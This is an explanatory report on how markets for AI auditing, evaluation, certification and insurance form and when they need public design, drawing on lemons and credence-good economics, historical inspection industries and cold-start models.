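# How markets for AI auditing, insurance and evaluation emerge, and when they need public design

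## What AI assurance markets are and what would count as emerging without design

AI assurance is any outside service that gives people grounds to trust claims about an AI system or its developer. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the British government's technology department (DSIT), describes it as a set of tools and techniques for measuring, evaluating and communicating the risks of AI. Those who rely on it include businesses that use AI, investors, insurers and the public. Some of this market has developed through private contracts. The economic question is how much assurance such contracts can provide and where a government has to step in.

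Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself. The agent listens to consultations, writes the clinical note and drafts the prescription. The vendor has built it on a model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The hospital cannot inspect how the agent works or the model it runs on.

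A buyer can ask the vendor questions, but checking the answers is harder. Legal 500's *Part 2* (2026), a guide for health-care buyers in Ontario, advises them to try to obtain training data sources, error rates, validation methods and known limitations. A column in Medical Economics (2026) describes the usual sale to a small practice, in which the demonstration is perfect and the salesperson knows more about the system than anyone in the clinic. Some of the 25 executives in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* found validation difficult when the AI is inside a vendor's platform or when they cannot run it on their own data. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), the publisher's account of the same research, lists testing environments among the significant gaps. Twenty-five executives are too few to show how common the problem is, but Mayo Clinic Platform's *AI for Sale* describes another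 survey in which more than a third of hospitals had not checked their models' accuracy locally. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* describes hospitals in that position as dependent on vendor promises.

### What each intermediary would sell

Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might take two thousand recorded consultations with different accents and drug names that sound alike, run them through the agent, and report how often the note is wrong. The hospital could pay for this, or the vendor could pay once and show the result to every hospital it deals with.

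An audit goes further into the company, using non-public information to check a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. If the vendor claims that it deletes recordings after thirty days and retests the agent whenever the underlying model changes, the auditor reads the logs and interviews the staff. The vendor is the natural customer because only it can open its records, although the people who need the answer are outside the company. Definitions of "audit" vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to checking a system's outcomes, usually after release, and uses "assurance" for work that also examines how people built the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes a company's practices in the audit itself. This broader definition suits frontier developers better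 because weak security or poor internal decisions can cause harm even when a model never reaches a customer.

Certification is a public statement by a third party that a product or firm meets a standard. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that assesses American health-care organisations, launched a voluntary AI certification on 1 June 2026. The first award went to a New Jersey health system in late July, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. The customer is the hospital. The assessment covers how a health system deploys and governs AI but does not certify individual products, as Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification* reports. A patient can learn from the certification that the hospital has a process for choosing and monitoring its AI agents, but not whether a particular agent writes accurate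 notes.

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a premium and promises to pay specified losses. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a case in which an AI scribe invents a critical line in a note, the physician misses it, and a fatal misdiagnosis follows. If the physician read the note and overlooked the error, this is ordinary malpractice and the professional liability policy should cover it. If the invented line passed straight into a prescription order with no human mistake in between, coverage depends on the policy's wording. A hospital learns about an AI agent from insurance only indirectly, when an insurer charges less for a safer product or declines to cover a dangerous one.

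### Lemons

Economists call the hospital's difficulty information asymmetry, which means that one side of a deal knows more about the goods than the other. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that it can shrink a market or even eliminate it. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Suppose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If everyone could see x, and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold.

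If only the owners can see quality, the owners who sell at a price of 1 are those whose cars are worth less than 1 to them. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and average quality falls to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, the average quality is p/2 and the buyer's valuation is 3p/4, which is always less than p. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car sells at any price, and the average loss is half a unit of value per car.

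Brundage and colleagues see the same danger among AI developers, where a careless company can spend less on safety work than a responsible one and still make similar claims.

In the same example, someone could profit from selling assurance with no government involved. The owner of a car of quality 1.6 would accept 1.6 for it, and an informed buyer would pay 2.4. Anyone who can identify the quality and credibly guarantee it can earn up to 0.8 on the sale. Akerlof describes this as the merchant's business, and he lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as other remedies. He left open who would supply them. He wrote that government intervention might make all parties better off, or private institutions might arise, though these tend to be large and their concentrated power can also do harm. So a lemons problem alone does not settle whether a public body should act.

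Trade in medical AI has not collapsed either. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, cited by Medical Economics, 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally, and 88% said validation by a trusted entity would help make them comfortable adopting it. The first figure measures use, not purchases, but together they suggest that many doctors use AI without the assurance they would like. If so, the damage would be more from poor products in use than from lost sales.

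In insurance, the buyer often knows more about the risk than the insurer does. Akerlof's example was medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, healthier applicants drop out, the average applicant becomes sicker, and there may be no premium at which the insurer breaks even. This problem is called adverse selection, and it would apply equally to an AI developer that knows its safeguards are weak and is keen to buy insurance.

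### Safety as a credence good

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine or a used car, only after using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings the term has since acquired. In one, customers don't know what they need. They can tell that a car runs after a repair, but not whether the repair was necessary. In the other, customers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods.

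AI safety is more like the tuna than the car repair. Suppose one agent makes a fatal error in every 10,000 consultations on average, and another makes one in every 100,000. A hospital that runs 5,000 consultations a year has about a 61% chance of seeing no fatal error that year with the worse agent and about a 95% chance with the better one, so a year without one is weak evidence about which agent it bought. The hospital may also blame a doctor for an error that began with the software. Buyers learn almost nothing from ordinary use about a danger that would appear once in several decades.

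The quality of assurance is hard to judge, as is the quality of the AI systems it describes. A hospital that reads an audit report can seldom tell whether the work was careful or lax, and the company being assessed has often paid for the audit.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) finds that, in theory, expert sellers have reason to deal honestly if three conditions hold: customers are alike; diagnosis and treatment are much cheaper from the same expert; and either customers can verify what they received or a liability rule protects them from inadequate treatment. Dulleck and colleagues then put 936 people into a laboratory market and varied liability, verifiability, reputation and competition in all sixteen combinations. Liability made a large difference and verifiability a small one at best, although standard theory predicted that either would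 be enough. Letting sellers build a reputation did little. Competition lowered prices and maximised trade, but without liability sellers still often supplied inadequate quality.

The experiment tested goods like car repairs, under a liability rule that sellers could not break. A real court can act only after someone has traced a harm to the product and proved it, which is difficult with AI. So the result doesn't show that lawsuits will make AI safe, though it is evidence against relying on reputation alone.

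### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

Even a hospital that knew everything the auditor knows would not pay for every test worth doing. It would pay to avoid harm to itself, such as a corrupted record, a day's lost work or a lawsuit, up to the amount it expects to lose. But some harm falls on third parties, and no customer has full reason to pay to protect them.

Patients are not party to the contract between the hospital and the vendor, but if the agent injures a patient, the hospital may owe damages and lose business. To that extent, the injury also harms the buyer. Who finally bears the loss matters for the market, and that may not be the person who was hurt. But if a criminal uses the same underlying model through a different account to attack a water company, the hospital loses no more than anyone else does.

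In a hypothetical example, an audit of the model's reliability costs $2 million and reduces the expected losses of each of 1,000 hospital customers by $3,000. Together the hospitals gain $3 million, so the developer can pay for the audit and recover the cost in its prices. A second audit, of the safeguards against criminal misuse, also costs $2 million. It reduces expected losses across society by $50 million, but only $100 of that goes to each hospital. The hospitals together would pay only $100,000 for it, so the developer could not recover the cost from them, even though the second audit reduces losses by far more than the first.

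The risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover include harms to buyers and harms to third parties. Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development, mostly harms third parties. Unintended behaviour can harm either group, as when an agent deletes a customer's files or injures a stranger. Theft of customer data hurts the buyer, while theft of the model may hurt third parties. The same audit can protect both groups to some extent, so a test that hospitals pay for may uncover a danger to others. But Brundage and colleagues argue that audits meant to inform private decisions place different demands on the auditor than audits meant to make a company's commitments credible.

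Developers have some self-interested reasons to pay for protecting third parties from harm. A court may order damages, though a company cannot pay more than it has. A bad accident may also turn the public against the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States as an example of an incident that can set back safer firms along with the one at fault. This risk gives developers a shared interest in each other's care, but it also lets each benefit from testing that a rival has paid for, and they warn that selective participation would put responsible companies at a disadvantage. Private demand for protection against third-party harm therefore exists but is lower than the harm would justify. The shortfall is likely to be greatest for catastrophes, where the losses far exceed anything the developer or its customers could bear.

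### Emergence and design

In this report, a market emerges spontaneously when it forms through private contracts, with no legal duty to buy and no designated intermediary. A designated intermediary is one that a public body has appointed, licensed, funded or made compulsory to use. For example, a market for evaluation emerges spontaneously when AI vendors hire evaluators because hospitals keep asking for test results.

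One way governments can design a market is to require purchase. Akerlof notes that some form of quality control covered about 85% of India's exports under a 1963 law. A mandate brings in customers who see no value in the service and who therefore have reason to look for the cheapest pass. Governments can also license suppliers, as they do doctors and barbers. This raises the standard of suppliers but obliges nobody to buy. Or governments can pay for the service themselves. Akerlof defended Medicare, American public health insurance for the elderly, arguing that everyone might be willing to pay the expected cost of cover and yet no private insurer could afford to offer it. The case for public payment is especially strong when the service protects the public at large.

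Governments can also convene the parties. In 2024, DSIT promised to build an information platform and a terminology tool, and to work with industry on a roadmap to trusted third-party assurance. This can help when buyers and suppliers are each waiting for the other to act first. It does little about the $2 million misuse audit, because its customers already know that the benefit goes to others. These forms of public design can also be combined. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the work while governments set minimum requirements for the auditors' independence and competence and punish negligent audits.

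Many arrangements fall between the two poles. A foundation may pay an evaluator to test models that no customer has asked it to test. No government designed this arrangement, but the evaluator's survival shows only that a donor values the work, and customers may or may not be willing to buy it. A developer may also hire an auditor to head off a law or please an official. That contract is formally voluntary, but its classification depends on whether the developer would renew it once the pressure had gone, which observers can often only guess.

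The Joint Commission's certificate is even harder to classify. No law requires hospitals to obtain it, but part of the Commission's authority comes from an older public arrangement. The New Jersey health system's digital chief told TechTarget that one reason hospitals respect the Commission is that the federal government relies on its accreditation when deciding which organisations can take part in Medicare.

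Three questions apply to each kind of assurance: whether a market starts, whether it produces true information, and whether it covers the largest risks. The number of firms is a poor guide to whether a market has started. DSIT found 524 suppliers of AI assurance in Britain in 2024, but nearly half of them were AI developers or in-house adopters. High demand doesn't show that the information is true, because an auditor with many clients may be selling them reassurance. A market can also produce true information but miss the largest risks. For example, evaluators could honestly measure a model's transcription errors for every hospital in the country without anyone paying them to test whether the same model helps someone build a weapon.

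## How auditors, testing laboratories and rating agencies arose in older industries

Merchants, insurers and shareholders paid outsiders to check ships, boilers and company accounts well before most laws required it. Financial auditing, product safety, shipping and credit all have records good enough to compare, mainly on who bore the losses, who first paid for the checks, what standard the inspectors applied and when the state became involved.

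### Company accounts

Shareholders give their money to managers they cannot easily watch. Economists call the resulting losses, and what both sides spend to prevent them, "agency costs." In *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, Watts and Zimmerman (1983) argued that audits arose because they reduce these costs, and that governments required them only later.

Suppose an honest founder wants to sell a company worth $1 million and stay on as its manager. Investors cannot tell that she is honest, so they expect her to waste or steal $100,000 and offer $900,000. If she pays $10,000 for an audit that cuts the expected loss to $20,000, they offer $980,000, and she ends up $70,000 better off. The investors also gain if they would otherwise have monitored her themselves or not invested. Both sides can therefore agree to an audit even if no law requires one.

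*Auditing and Audit Firms in Germany Before 1931* (Evans, 2003) summarises historical evidence from the English merchant guilds of the eleventh century to the 1930s. Directors or shareholders did the early audits themselves. Professionals took over in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century and in the United States in the early twentieth. By then companies were larger and more numerous, and professional associations had made it easier to find a competent, independent auditor.

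The British dates only partly fit Watts and Zimmerman's argument. Parliament first required company audits in 1844, dropped the requirement for most sectors in 1856 and restored it in 1900. The earliest associations of accountants formed in Edinburgh and Glasgow in 1853, while the first requirement was still in force, so the law may have helped the profession to start. Germany is harder to reconcile with the argument. Annual audits stayed voluntary there until 1931, and demand grew slowly even though German companies also had outside shareholders. German auditors lobbied for state regulation of their trade. Evans traces the difference to the purposes of German audits, the structure of the market and the origins of the profession. Early German share companies also needed a state licence and were supervised by the state, which may have given investors less reason to pay for an auditor.

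Before the 1930s, no federal law required most American public companies to have an audit. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, collected annual reports of 1,528 companies, dating up to 1940, from two archives and used software to find the audit statements. The share of companies with an auditor rose from under 30% in 1900 to about 80% by 1933. The following year, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, which made audits compulsory for companies on stock exchanges.

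The average share of companies that were audited was about 16 percentage points higher after 1934 than before. Most of the increase continued an earlier trend, and Bourveau and colleagues put it at between 4 and 6 points after accounting for that trend. They also compared companies under the mandate with companies outside it, such as railroads and firms whose shares traded off the exchanges. The largest estimated difference was about 8 points, and none was statistically significant. Companies that the mandate forced to hire an auditor saw no significant change in market value, or in how easily their shares traded, relative to companies that already had one.

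So most large American companies bought audits before the federal government required them. But not all of the 80% did so entirely by choice, because the New York Stock Exchange, where 56% of the sample traded, had been asking companies that listed there to commit to annual audits since April 1932. That was a private rule, though the exchange may have adopted it to keep Congress from stepping in, less than three years after the 1929 crash. The SEC also left accounting and auditing standards to the profession at first, so the study offers little evidence about what stricter public oversight would have done.

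Early auditors took their standards from textbooks and each other. In 1932, in a case about a fraudulent company, a court held that outsiders could sue an auditor for gross negligence as well as fraud. Leading auditors responded by promising less. They moved from certifying a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted rules. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2025) conclude that early regulation mostly codified existing practice. Private standard-setting made audits more uniform but also narrowed what investors could learn from them.

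A frontier developer that raises money from investors has the same reason as the founder above to hire someone to check its accounts. Its investors, like the hospitals, would gain little from an audit of its safeguards against criminal misuse.

### Electrical goods and steam boilers

Fire insurers funded the first American laboratory for electrical safety because they were already paying for fires. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* reports that fires kept breaking out at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, which had at least 100,000 electric bulbs, and that they worried the city's insurers. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports no major electrical fire at the fair. Both accounts can be true if the fires were small. Two insurers' associations gave modest support to William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who had inspected the fair's wiring. In March 1894 he began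 testing products above a fire patrol station with $350 worth of equipment.

Merrill first tested an asbestos paper that its manufacturer described as non-absorbent and impossible to burn. It absorbed water, but he could not make it burn. The laboratory ran 75 tests in its first year and 1,000 in its first five, and in 1898 it published a list of approved devices. It issued its first written standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, nine years after testing began. In 1905 Merrill began visiting a factory regularly to check that a listed fire extinguisher still met the requirements, and by 1907 the laboratory had inspectors in 67 cities.

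Manufacturers had a reason to cooperate, because the 1901 charter of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) directed it to contract with them about recommending their appliances to insurers. Around 1916, manufacturers' testing fees covered UL's costs, and the insurers stopped their direct support after 22 years. Manufacturers could still sell products without UL's approval. An electric iron introduced in 1912 sold well although early models often started fires, and UL did not list an electric iron until 1926. Insurers' preferences influenced products that property owners expected an insurer to ask about, but perhaps had less effect on what households bought for themselves.

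According to a companion entry to Wernick's, UL has no power to approve or ban products, but government agencies now often require a test by UL or another laboratory before they allow a product to be used.

Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. American boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days in the 1850s, according to the company's own history, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. Many factory owners assumed that a boiler would occasionally explode and kill a worker or two. The founders thought that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would also guarantee its quality. If Hartford's inspector passed a weak boiler and it exploded, Hartford paid for the damage. Hartford had accepted a form of liability by contract, and in the laboratory market of Dulleck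 and colleagues, liability made sellers treat customers better.

The company took its inspections seriously. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that by April 1869 the company had about 2,500 boilers under its care, and that when one in Providence suffered slight damage, it sent an inspector and paid for the repair. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). They considered 163 of the defects dangerous, or about one for every six boilers. The company's specifications soon became the usual standard for building and maintaining boilers. HSB's company history does not credit the law with any part in this, but such a history is unlikely to discuss rival explanations.

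An explosion that killed factory workers also destroyed the owner's boiler, so an owner who paid to protect the boiler also protected the workers, who did not have to buy anything. The boiler precedent therefore fits a clinical AI agent's errors, which can harm the hospital as well as the patient, but not criminal misuse of AI against strangers.

Test results for an AI model are also less likely to stay valid than those for a fire door. An inspector can visit the factory to check that it still makes the door the same way. But a developer may alter a model the week after the test, and a model that is harmless in one product can be dangerous in another that gives it access to more tools.

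### Ships

In eighteenth-century London, a merchant choosing a ship or an underwriter pricing its insurance had to examine the vessel themselves or trust second-hand reports. In 1760 a group at Edward Lloyd's coffee house formed a society to collect this information for all of them. The University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* describes how the society graded each ship with a letter for the hull and a number for the equipment, A1 being the best. Subscriptions to the society's annual register, which began in 1764, paid for its surveyors, according to Lloyd’s Register's *Brief history*.

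The customers were therefore the people who would lose money if the ship sank. Most of the society's committee were underwriters, and they fined subscribers who showed the book to anyone else, since a reader who could borrow a copy had no need to buy one. English courts also contributed to the market from the start. Lloyd's *Coffee and commerce* recounts that lawsuits over the Mills Frigate, an insured ship that had left port weak and leaking, established in 1764 that a ship had to be seaworthy when it set out. An owner with a rotten hull therefore risked having no insurance.

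Control by the underwriters nearly destroyed the register. In 1797 the committee decided that a London-built ship could keep its first-class rating for thirteen years, but an identical ship built at another British port could keep it for only eight. Angry shipowners started their own register two years later. The two groups accused each other of bias, and subscribers began to doubt both registers. The underwriters' society admitted in 1829 that it had lost an average of £500 a year for two decades. By 1833 it had 163 subscribers and its rival had 75, and the shipowners were using their own money to keep their register running.

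The two registers merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new Lloyd's Register had 721 subscribers in its first year. It paid surveyors three or four times what skilled city workers earned, moved them between ports and barred them from owning any part of a ship they inspected. Private parties designed all of this, after 35 years of quarrelling and near-bankruptcy. The University of Oxford study concludes that competition had made the ratings less accurate. But a single register run by underwriters had caused the dispute, and the merger changed who governed the register as well as ending the competition.

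The government became involved after the register had earned its reputation. From 1862 the society refused to classify ships with untested cables. Parliament made such tests compulsory in 1864, using the society's specifications. Less careful testing firms then appeared, and in 1871 the government asked the society to do all the testing, saying that it could trust nobody else to be impartial. In this small case, compulsory demand attracted lax suppliers, and the government responded by designating an intermediary. The society next addressed overloading, which could sink an A1 ship as easily as a poor one. In 1874, over shipowners' objections, it began requiring a minimum height of deck above the water for classification, and Parliament made the rule law in 1890.

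A surveyor could walk around a ship in dock and look at its timbers. An AI evaluator can send questions to a released model like any other customer, but cannot examine an unreleased model, or the developer's security, without the developer's consent. The early history of Lloyd's Register gives little guidance on how inspectors obtain access when the owner can refuse.

### Railroad bonds

In April 1909, John Moody published letter grades for most American railroad bonds, which are loans that investors make to a railroad and can sell to each other. He did not need the railroads' consent, and they paid him nothing. He sold the book for $12.50, about $367 today, and advertised it to ordinary investors in the New York Times as well as to financial institutions (Frydman 2024).

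Moody worked largely from public accounts, and no regulation required anyone to use his ratings. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) examined whether investors nevertheless learned anything from them. It compared bonds whose grades were worse than market prices had implied with other bonds given the same grades. After publication, investors demanded a higher return for holding the first group, and its yields rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points more than yields on the others, or roughly 3% to 5% of the average yield.

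Bernstein and colleagues also studied the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell a bond, which tends to be wide when some traders know more than others. Moody had chosen to rate the better railroads, so comparing rated and unrated bonds directly would have been misleading. But he rated all the bonds of any railroad that had some good ones, so the researchers could use the quality of a railroad's other bonds to estimate the effect of receiving a rating. They found that a rating narrowed the gap substantially. A simple grade was apparently useful even to people who could have worked through the accounts themselves.

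Bernstein and colleagues distinguish a rater's influence from its accuracy, because a rater can move prices and still be wrong. Private rating began before regulations relied on ratings, but after the railroads were already regulated. Federal examiners had been inspecting railroads since 1906, as Bourveau and colleagues note, which may have made the published figures that Moody's used more trustworthy.

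Three other firms entered the bond-rating business between 1916 and 1924. According to Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, a federal regulator barred banks in 1936 from buying bonds rated speculative in "recognized rating manuals", and in 1975 the SEC named the agencies whose ratings would count in its own rules. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Many critics link this change to the inflated mortgage ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

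An evaluator can copy part of Moody's method by testing publicly available AI models and selling the results. But Moody had detailed financial accounts to work from, while AI developers publish no comparable figures on how well their safeguards work. Moody's readers could also make or save money on the bonds they traded, whereas people who might be harmed by a misused model have no similar way to profit from learning about its safeguards.

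### When private inspection took hold

In the older industries that developed safety inspection, losses were frequent enough to learn from. A boiler exploded every four days, or about ninety times a year, so an insurer could estimate a premium and see whether inspected boilers exploded less often. Lloyd's Register based its shipbuilding rules partly on records of which designs had sunk. Audits also seem to have spread faster after corporate scandals. Everyday AI failures, such as errors in clinical notes, could produce similar records, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. Nuclear power, where accidents are rare and very large, relied on insurance pools and special legislation.

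Insurance also concentrated many small losses in a few firms. A single household had little reason to fund a laboratory to prevent electrical fires, but an association of fire insurers could expect to pay for many such fires. Assessment could also be funded without this concentration. By 1930, ten million Americans owned shares in listed companies, and the companies paid for audits because suspicious investors would otherwise have offered less for their shares. Moody could afford to sell to scattered investors because the same book served them all. A concentrated payer matters most when each inspection is expensive and the assessed firm would gain little from a good result. Insurers can fill this role in AI only if their policies cover AI losses, because otherwise they save nothing by testing it.

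Refusing inspection could make insurance hard to get in several of these markets. Hartford would not insure a boiler it had not examined, and a ship built outside Lloyd's Register's rules was labeled "experimental", which deterred insurers. Railroads could not stop Moody from rating them. Company managers had more freedom to refuse audits, and about a fifth of the firms studied by Bourveau and colleagues still had no auditor in 1933. Firms that never adopted audits were on average larger and more profitable than the rest and paid dividends more often, so their investors may have worried less about what the accounts left out. The conglomerate Kreuger & Toll notoriously resisted audits while running a pyramid scheme, and collapsed in 1932. Bourveau and colleagues cite earlier research that credits the collapse with helping to pass the securities laws. Like the large unaudited companies, a frontier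 developer with eager investors may be able to raise money without outside inspection.

All of this evidence may suffer from survivorship bias. Hartford, UL and Lloyd's Register are well known because they succeeded, and much of what people know about them comes from their own histories. If ten industries had frequent losses and concentrated insurers, but private inspection took hold in only three, historians would have the same three company histories and very little about the other seven industries. If the two shipping registers had run out of money in 1833, shipping might now be an example of a market that failed.

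This problem affects the auditing study less because Bourveau and colleagues sampled companies rather than successful auditors, so they could count the companies that had no audit. Their sample still omits companies whose reports did not survive in an archive. A better test would select industries by their conditions, before checking whether private assurance appeared, and then count those where it did not. Without that count, the older cases show that private assurance can form and suggest what helped it, but they do not show how often it forms.

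Success also took decades. American audit rates took 33 years to rise from under 30% to about 80%, and UL depended on insurers' money for its first 22 years. Ships and boilers changed slowly enough for inspectors to catch up, although Lloyd's Register still refused to classify a steel ship in 1863. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a market that matured as slowly would leave many generations of models without adequate checks.

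## Why a new assurance market may fail to start

Fire insurers' support let William Henry Merrill test electrical goods for years before manufacturers' fees covered his costs. An assessor without such a backer needs AI vendors to pay for audits, and vendors will pay only if customers care about the result. But a customer such as a hospital has little reason to learn what a certificate means if hardly any vendor holds one. Economists call this a cold-start problem, in which a new market fails to begin because each side gains from joining only once the other has joined.

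The assessor also has to invest. If it spends $1 million on tests and staff before its first audit and then earns $50,000 per audit, it needs twenty customers to recover the money, and a lender looking for those customers today might find none.

### Two stable outcomes

In an invented example, an AI vendor can pay $200,000 for an audit and receive a certificate valid for a year. The certificate earns the vendor $1 million times the share of hospitals that ask for it, or $300,000 if 30% ask. Asking costs a hospital $5,000 a year, mostly in staff time, and saves it $20,000 times the share of vendors that have a certificate. The example starts with identical vendors and identical hospitals.

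| Share of the other side that has joined | Vendor's net gain from an audit | Hospital's net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$200,000 | −$5,000 |
| 10% | −$100,000 | −$3,000 |
| 25% | $50,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $800,000 | $15,000 |

If nobody else has joined, a vendor that buys an audit loses $200,000, and a hospital that asks for one wastes $5,000. If everybody else has joined, a vendor that drops out gives up $800,000, and a hospital gives up $15,000. Both outcomes are stable because no vendor or hospital can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The market can therefore stay empty indefinitely, even though everyone would prefer that all joined.

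A small start does not help. Suppose enthusiasts persuade 10% of vendors and 10% of hospitals to join. Each vendor spends $200,000 on an audit that earns it $100,000, and each hospital spends $5,000 to save $2,000. Because both lose money, the vendors let their certificates lapse, the hospitals stop asking for them, and participation falls back to zero. An observer might conclude that nobody wanted the service, although every vendor and hospital would have gained if all of them had joined.

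One large customer can start the market. If a hospital group with 25% of demand announces that it will buy only from certified vendors, a certificate is worth $250,000 to each vendor, which is $50,000 more than it costs, so every vendor buys an audit. The other hospitals can then save $20,000 by spending $5,000, so they start asking for certificates too. The group could later drop its requirement and the market would survive, because the remaining 75% of demand is far above the 20% at which a vendor breaks even. A group with 15% of demand would have been too small to start the market. The larger group must also be willing to wait for the first audits, and vendors must believe that it will not buy an uncertified product in the meantime.

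Costs differ among real firms, and this can reverse the result. Suppose audit costs are spread evenly among vendors from $0 to $400,000, and the cost of asking is spread evenly among hospitals from $0 to $10,000, so the averages are the same as before. If 10% of each side joins, a certificate is worth $100,000, which covers the cost for a quarter of vendors. Asking saves $2,000, which covers the cost for a fifth of hospitals. In the next round half of each side joins, and in the round after that everyone joins. The market grows because a few firms can join cheaply, perhaps because they already keep the necessary records for another purpose. If every audit cost at least $150,000, participation would still fall from 10% to zero.

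Differences among hospitals and vendors can also keep a market small. Suppose costs are as in the original example, except that 10% of vendors pay only $100,000 for an audit, and 15% of hospitals ask for certificates regardless of what others do. Those vendors earn $150,000 and stay. The other vendors would lose $50,000, and the other hospitals would save only $2,000 by asking, so neither group joins. A few busy assessors are therefore weak evidence that a market is about to grow rapidly.

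All of this assumes the audits work. If they missed the errors that matter, hospitals would save nothing by asking for audits, and it would be better if the market never started.

### Paying one side to join

A market is two-sided when an intermediary serves two groups and each group benefits from the other's presence. In *Chicken & Egg*, Caillaud and Jullien (2003) modelled competition between such intermediaries, with internet matching services in mind. In one strategy, "divide and conquer", the intermediary charges one side so little, or pays it so much, that its members join even if they expect nobody on the other side. The other side then has a reason to join, and the intermediary recovers its loss by charging them.

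Suppose the example has 50 vendors and 1,000 hospitals of equal size, and that each audit costs the assessor $200,000. The assessor could give free audits to 13 vendors, or 26% of them, for $2.6 million. Each hospital would then save $5,200 by asking for certificates, slightly more than asking costs it. It would be cheaper to pay 250 hospitals $5,000 each to ask, which would cost $1.25 million in total and make an audit worthwhile for every vendor. Once all the hospitals ask, the assessor can charge $250,000 for an audit and make a profit of $2.5 million a year from the 50 vendors. That would repay the subsidy and the assessor's initial $1 million within a year.

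The plan can fail if hospitals take the money and ignore the certificates. In Caillaud and Jullien's model, intermediaries can base prices on use as well as on who the user is. An assessor could likewise pay a hospital only when it buys a certified product.

Competition is a harder problem, because once hospitals ask for certificates, a rival that has paid no subsidies can offer the same audit for $205,000. The first assessor must match that price and may never recover what it spent on subsidies, so it may decide not to start the market. Caillaud and Jullien find that intermediaries have an incentive to let customers use several of them at once, because this weakens competition. That is less likely to help here, since few vendors would pay for two audits of the same product. The first assessor's best protection may be a certificate that hospitals trust more than its rivals', but that trust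 takes time to earn.

### Standards, loss records and updates

AI assurance also has circular problems of its own. Customers hesitate to buy audits without a technical standard, but people usually need experience from doing audits before they know what a standard should test. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists unclear quality as one of the barriers to growth in this market. It considers certifying assessors' methods and accrediting their firms as remedies, but concludes that the market is not yet mature enough to benefit fully from either.

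Buyers have some reason to be wary. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Such distrust lowers the $20,000 that a hospital in the example expects to save.

*Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, explains why a common measure is hard to find. Car buyers can compare stopping distances, but fairness means something different in a chatbot, a camera system and a hiring tool. Even within one company, engineers may take "explainability" to mean a picture of which inputs influenced the result, while managers expect reasons they can give the person affected. Resaro argues that an AI vendor loses nothing by refusing to answer a question about performance, whereas a car dealer who refused to state a stopping distance would lose the sale.

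Competing standards also divide demand. If 45% of the hospitals in the example ask for the same certificate, that should be more than enough to justify a $200,000 audit. But if they split equally between three incompatible certificates, each is worth only $150,000 to a vendor, so no vendor buys an audit.

An assurance market can start without a written standard. Underwriters Laboratories tested products for years before it issued one. But the insurers who used its results knew its founder, Merrill, and could rely on his judgement, whereas a hospital that deals with dozens of unfamiliar assessors needs some other way to compare them.

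Insurers could help by charging audited companies less, but to set the discount they need to know how much an audit reduces losses. That requires records of losses at audited and unaudited companies, which insurers build up mainly by selling cover and paying claims. Hartford Steam Boiler had frequent boiler explosions to learn from. Most policies today do not mention AI, according to *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), which was written for the AI insurer Armilla. A claim paid under such a policy may never be recorded as an AI loss.

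The third loop comes from updates. Resaro points out that a system good enough at launch may not stay that way. Suppose the vendor in the example updates its model every two months and needs a new audit each time. Six audits a year cost $1.2 million, so the vendor loses money even if every hospital asks for them. This is no longer a cold-start problem, because coordination could not make the audits profitable. If the vendor instead needs one full audit and five partial retests at $40,000 each, the total falls to $400,000, and the market can work once 40% of hospitals ask, twice the original share. Cheaper retesting may therefore help this market more than publicity would.

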